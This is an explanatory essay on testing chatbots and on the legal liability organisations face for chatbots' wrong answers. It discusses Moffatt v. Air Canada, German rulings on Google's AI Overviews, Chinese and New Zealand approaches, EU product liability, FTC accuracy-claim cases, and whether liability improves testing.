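Testing directly whether independent review reduces severe errors would be difficult, because most organisations run too few chatbots. Suppose a government randomly assigned ten chatbots to independent review and ten to its usual process, hoping to detect a fall in severe errors from 2% of answers to 1%. If all the answers were independent, it would need about 2,320 per group. But answers from the same chatbot tend to share its faults. With a correlation of only 0.01 between answers from the same chatbot, ten chatbots would provide less information than 1,000 independent answers, however many answers the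 experts marked. The study would need at least 24 chatbots in each group, and in practice considerably more.

A cheaper experiment could test the reviewers instead. Researchers would prepare release files with planted faults, such as a reference answer that lacks a condition, test questions the developers had already used, or a language nobody had tested. They would randomly assign the files to reviewers from the product team's department or to outsiders, then count the faults each group found and the chatbots each would have approved.

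## Legal responsibility for wrong answers

When someone loses money because of a chatbot's answer and sues, the organisation's internal records become evidence. Test results and logs may show that the organisation took care, or that it knew about a fault and did not fix it. Which records matter depends on the kind of claim, and courts have decided only a few such cases.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

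On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The answer linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a partial refund. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't refund the difference.

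Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The tribunal treated it as a claim of *negligent misrepresentation*, a careless statement that misleads someone and causes a loss. The table is based on the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed him a duty of care | It did, because he was its customer |
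| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot contradicted the airline's own policy page |
| It made the statement negligently | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| He reasonably relied on the statement | He had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another |
| He lost money as a result | He would not have flown at short notice if he had known he must pay full fare |

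Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal considered the chatbot just part of the website, and the airline responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page, but did not explain why customers should have to check one page against another.

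The airline's other arguments failed for lack of evidence. It relied on its contract terms without supplying a copy, and it wanted credit for a C$200 coupon that Moffatt said he had never accepted. It also didn't supply the bereavement fare, so the tribunal used the figure of about C$380 each way that an agent had given Moffatt by phone.

The award was C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The fares and taxes listed in the decision differ by C$670.88, so addition errors seem to have reduced Moffatt's damages by C$20.

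The Air Canada decision is a poor guide to how much testing counts as reasonable care. The airline did not explain what kind of chatbot it used, so the tribunal had no test results to weigh. An airline that could show that fares specialists had marked hundreds of its chatbot's answers could at least have argued that it had taken reasonable care. But a single test question about refunds after travel might well have revealed the error.

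The small-claims ruling does not bind other courts. The duty of care also came from a commercial relationship, so someone suing a tax agency over its free chatbot would need a different argument that the agency owed them one. The ruling has still been influential. New Zealand's consumer regulator cited it in a presentation to businesses, *Navigating the rise of AI*. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) suggests that South African courts may well reason the same way, though no reported case there has tested the point.

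### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

A German court went further than the Canadian tribunal in one respect by holding a company responsible without asking whether it had been careless. The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates above its search results. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the word for "scam" to searches for a German publishing house, and those searches produced overviews that began with "Yes". One described the publisher as known for dubious practices such as subscription traps. The system had apparently confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source it cited, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publisher.

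The publisher and its subsidiary complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

On 28 May, Munich's Regional Court I granted an interim injunction barring Google from repeating most of the claims (LG München I, 2026). Each breach could cost Google up to €250,000.

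The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements. A list of search results shows what other people have written, so German courts have generally held search engines responsible only after someone reports an obvious violation. The overviews answered the question in new words, arranged the material under new headings and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google chose to offer the system and controls its algorithms, so it is responsible for the results.

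Google argued that the links showed users where the information came from, and that users know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users could check the links but held that this does not excuse a false statement. It compared Google to newspapers, which can be liable for a self-contained claim on the front page even if the article inside corrects it. The overview was also self-contained and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court also reasoned that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

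The court also thought Google could check an overview by comparing it with the pages it was based on. It did not decide whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint, because Google had received one by both email and form and still had not checked. An organisation whose staff send complainants from one inbox to another may therefore already be on notice of the error.

Changing the answer did not end the case. Later overviews told readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company, but Google had given no binding promise, and the court saw a risk that the old claims would return. That risk is hard to rule out when a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

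The ruling is less useful to someone who acted on bad advice. The publishers obtained an order to stop rather than compensation, and their case concerned an answer about them, not one they had relied on as users. Google said in June that it would appeal and called the errors "specific and narrow", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging, citing rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm under different branches of law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle part of the matter nationally.

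### Rulings that favoured the company

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results about perfumes that imitate well-known brands. According to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court held that users understand such summaries as drawn from other websites and that the operator only provides the technical framework. The competition claim failed because the parties were not competitors, as kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II* reports. The two courts disagree about whose words a summary contains, but the Berlin court did not have to decide who is legally responsible for a false accusation.

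A Chinese ruling dealt with a more ordinary case, in which a user got a wrong answer. A man asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

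CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) explains the court's reasons. A chatbot has no legal capacity to make a promise, and nothing showed that the company had meant to make this one. The court classed generative AI as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault. Chinese rules require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, but not to ensure that every answer is correct. The company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in prominent places on the screen. It had also completed the required security filings and produced evidence of several layers of guardrails. The user had suffered no actual harm. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final, though the court has not published the full text.

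An airline or a tax office would find it harder to use this defence. The court stressed that a general-purpose chatbot receives unpredictable questions on every subject, so the provider cannot realistically check each answer. A tax office covers one subject and publishes the guidance itself. The court also said that services in areas such as health care and psychological counselling must meet stricter requirements.

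China's Supreme People's Court has since made fault the general basis of liability for harm caused by AI, unless existing law provides otherwise. Zhao reports in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that, under the court's opinions of 7 September 2026, judges should consider the system's autonomy, transparency and risks, the precautions taken, and how far each party could foresee and control the harm. The opinions guide judges but do not create new law.

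Under such a rule, the outcome of a case can depend on a company's records. Liang, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG, observes that Chinese providers have successfully defended claims when they could show strong controls, repeated warnings and technical safeguards such as retrieval-augmented generation. She advises keeping incident logs and every past version of the on-screen warnings.

### Misleading answers under consumer law

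Consumer law can apply to a wrong answer even if no customer sues. On 18 November 2026, New Zealand's Commerce Commission, which enforces the country's consumer and competition law, published guidance for businesses that use AI. According to Xinhua's *New Zealand regulator issues AI guidance for businesses* (2026), the commission's deputy chair, Anne Callinan, said, "Using AI does not shift that accountability and responsibility."

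The Commerce Commission's guidance explains how existing law applies to AI, including the Fair Trading Act 1986, which prohibits misleading conduct. A business may be responsible if its chatbot promises a refund policy that the business doesn't offer, even if an outside supplier built the chatbot, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026). The Commission recommends regular tests of customer-facing chatbots. A business can face a penalty of up to NZ$600,000 for each breach, according to Strydom's *What the Commerce Commission's Guidance Means for Employers* (2026). Penalties could add up quickly if a chatbot gives hundreds of customers the same wrong answer.

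This law mainly concerns whether the answer was misleading, not how hard the company tried to get it right. If a chatbot misstates a refund policy, the answer is still false however well the chatbot performed in tests, though evidence of care may affect the penalty. The most useful evidence is the conversation itself and the screen as the customer saw it, including the size and position of any warning.

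The Commission acknowledges in *Q and As AI webinar* that the Fair Trading Act deals with conduct after it occurs, unlike newer digital laws that set rules in advance. A business therefore doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a chatbot. The Act covers only conduct in trade, so a free government chatbot about benefits would probably fall outside it.

The Commerce Commission pursues the kind of error that a chatbot might make. The day after it published the guidance, it announced charges against Air New Zealand for allegedly misleading passengers about compensation for disrupted flights (*News and updates*, 2026). The announcement does not mention a chatbot.

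### Product liability in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including software that runs in the cloud, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

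The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. It could therefore help a patient who became seriously ill after a symptom checker advised waiting. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not help someone whom a chatbot misled into missing a tax deadline or buying a full-price ticket.

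That patient would still face an unsettled legal question. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, information is not a product. Under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's maker could argue that a wrong answer is also only information. The patient could reply that the software itself is unsafe if it misses emergencies. That reply seems stronger for a dedicated symptom checker than for a general-purpose chatbot, but no court has yet been able to apply the new directive.

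If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, which could include logs, test results and earlier complaints about the same error. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. An organisation that markets a supplier's chatbot under its own name counts as a manufacturer, so it cannot simply refer the patient to the supplier.

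### Proof behind advertised accuracy

A company can also break the law by exaggerating how good its chatbot is, regardless of what the chatbot tells any one customer. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's and had not employed lawyers to check it. An order that became final in early 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations, so no court examined what evidence would have been enough.

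Another FTC order shows how a real test can fail to support a claim. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that the tool was 53% accurate on general text in independent tests. Its model was trained mainly on academic writing. A chatbot company would make the same mistake if it tested its chatbot on questions written by tax specialists and advertised the resulting accuracy to the public.

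The lower a claimed error rate is, the more evidence it takes to prove. In 2024 Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records, settled with the attorney general of Texas over its claim of less than one severe hallucination per 100,000. Pieces denied breaking the law. By the rule of three, experts would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe errors to support the claimed rate.

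New Zealand's Commerce Commission likewise expects businesses to have reasonable grounds for claims about a product, and warns that AI output alone may not prove a claim. An organisation that advertises an accuracy figure should therefore keep the test questions, the experts' marks, the marking rule and a record of the version tested.

The table compares the evidence that matters most under each kind of claim.

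| Claim | What the organisation did wrong | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It took too little care, and someone lost money or suffered harm | Tests before release, known faults, speed of repair |
| Misleading conduct | It gave customers a false impression | The full conversation and the screen |
| Product liability | It supplied a defective product that injured someone or damaged property | Logs, version tested, similar failures |
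| Unsupported advertising | It made a claim without adequate proof | Test questions, marks and marking rule |
| German injunction over a false statement | It made the statement its own | The answer, its sources and the date of any complaint |

### Warnings as a defence

Courts have treated warnings differently. The Canadian tribunal saw no reason why a customer should double-check an airline's own website. The Munich court did not count links in Google's favor. The overviews carried no visible warning, so the court did not have to decide what difference a prominent one would have made. In Hangzhou, repeated warnings helped the company win.

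Warnings about errors helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia state court decided in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen the warnings, soon found out that the claim was false and never published it. The court ruled that a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken the answer as fact. It also found no evidence that OpenAI was negligent and no loss to the host.

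The outcomes differed largely because the journalist was sceptical and could check the answer, whereas Moffatt was asking a company about its own rules. A warning on a tax agency's chatbot fits poorly with the chatbot's purpose, which is to save people from searching the agency's website. If users rarely act on warnings, an organisation that knows this will also find it harder to argue that a warning amounted to reasonable care.

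A warning that states what the answer has assumed, such as the charity's legal form, should count for more than a general one. Under the EU directive, a warning cannot remove liability to an injured person, although it can affect the level of safety people may expect.

### When a chatbot needs approval first

Most of this law applies after something has gone wrong. Health and financial rules can require approval before anyone uses the chatbot.

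| What the chatbot does | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Tells patients in the US what condition they may have | Authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), depending on the risk |
| Gives patients in the EU information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | Usually an assessment by an independent body under the Medical Device Regulation |
| Recommends a particular investment to a person in the UK | Authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority, and a check that the investment suits the person |
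| Explains a tax or benefit rule in the UK | No sector-specific approval |

American law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if its recommendations go to health professionals. A chatbot that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for that exemption.

Whether medical device rules apply to a chatbot depends largely on the purpose its maker markets it for. Two chatbots could give the same answer about chest pain, and only the one marketed as a symptom checker might need approval. This gives makers a reason to describe a chatbot as a general information service, even if they know that many people ask it about symptoms.

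In finance, the rules that apply depend more on what the chatbot tells the customer. Explaining how index funds work is information, but telling a particular person to buy one is advice, even if the firm labels it otherwise. In April 2026, the UK introduced an intermediate category, *targeted support*, which lets firms with the right permission make suggestions designed for a group of people in similar circumstances without fully assessing each person. A firm that uses a chatbot for this has to test whether the chatbot puts people in the right group, as well as whether its statements are true.

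None of these rules sets one accuracy figure for all chatbots. Approval means a regulator or assessor accepted the evidence for a stated purpose, so a hospital that uses the chatbot for something else needs new evidence.

### Whether liability improves testing

Supporters of liability argue that an organisation will test more carefully if it has to pay for its mistakes. The Munich court found that Google could have compared the overviews with their sources and had not done so even after a complaint. The threat of a fine gives Google a reason to start making that comparison. Liability also moves the cost of an error from someone like Moffatt, who could not have prevented it, to the company that could have.

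Opponents of liability fear that companies will withdraw useful services or make them refuse too many questions. China's Supreme People's Court cited the risk of discouraging innovation as a reason for its fault rule. Grünecker warns that treating every AI summary as the operator's own statement could encourage overly restrictive moderation. The concern is reasonable, especially for free public services. A tax office that must pay for wrong answers could reduce its legal risk by answering almost nothing, since it earns no money from the answers it gives. Google argued in Munich that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence.

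Nobody appears to have measured the effect of liability on chatbots, and research on doctors has had mixed results. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military patients who could not sue over their care. They found that the possibility of a lawsuit increased hospital treatment by about 5% without measurably improving patients' health. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable harm in hospitals rose after five American states limited malpractice damages. Liability may therefore lead to wasteful caution in some decisions and better safety in others.

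When losses are small, the threat of individual lawsuits is probably too weak to change companies' behavior much. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 airline passengers the wrong refund rule, and each loses C$650. The total loss is C$650,000, but if only 1% of the passengers claim, the airline pays C$6,500. Having experts mark 1,000 answers at five minutes each and C$100 an hour would cost about C$8,300, so the airline spends less by paying those who claim than by testing. If a regulator can impose a penalty or require refunds for everyone affected, testing becomes cheaper.

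A fault rule encourages organisations to run tests they can prove they carried out, but it leaves users to bear the losses from errors that careful testing missed. Strict liability compensates more of those users and gives organisations a reason to prevent harm by any means, including having the chatbot refuse to answer. The case for making the operator pay is strong when a chatbot explains the operator's own refund policy, because the operator wrote the policy and can check the answers against it. The case is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot that receives questions about universities, airlines and tax systems all over the world.
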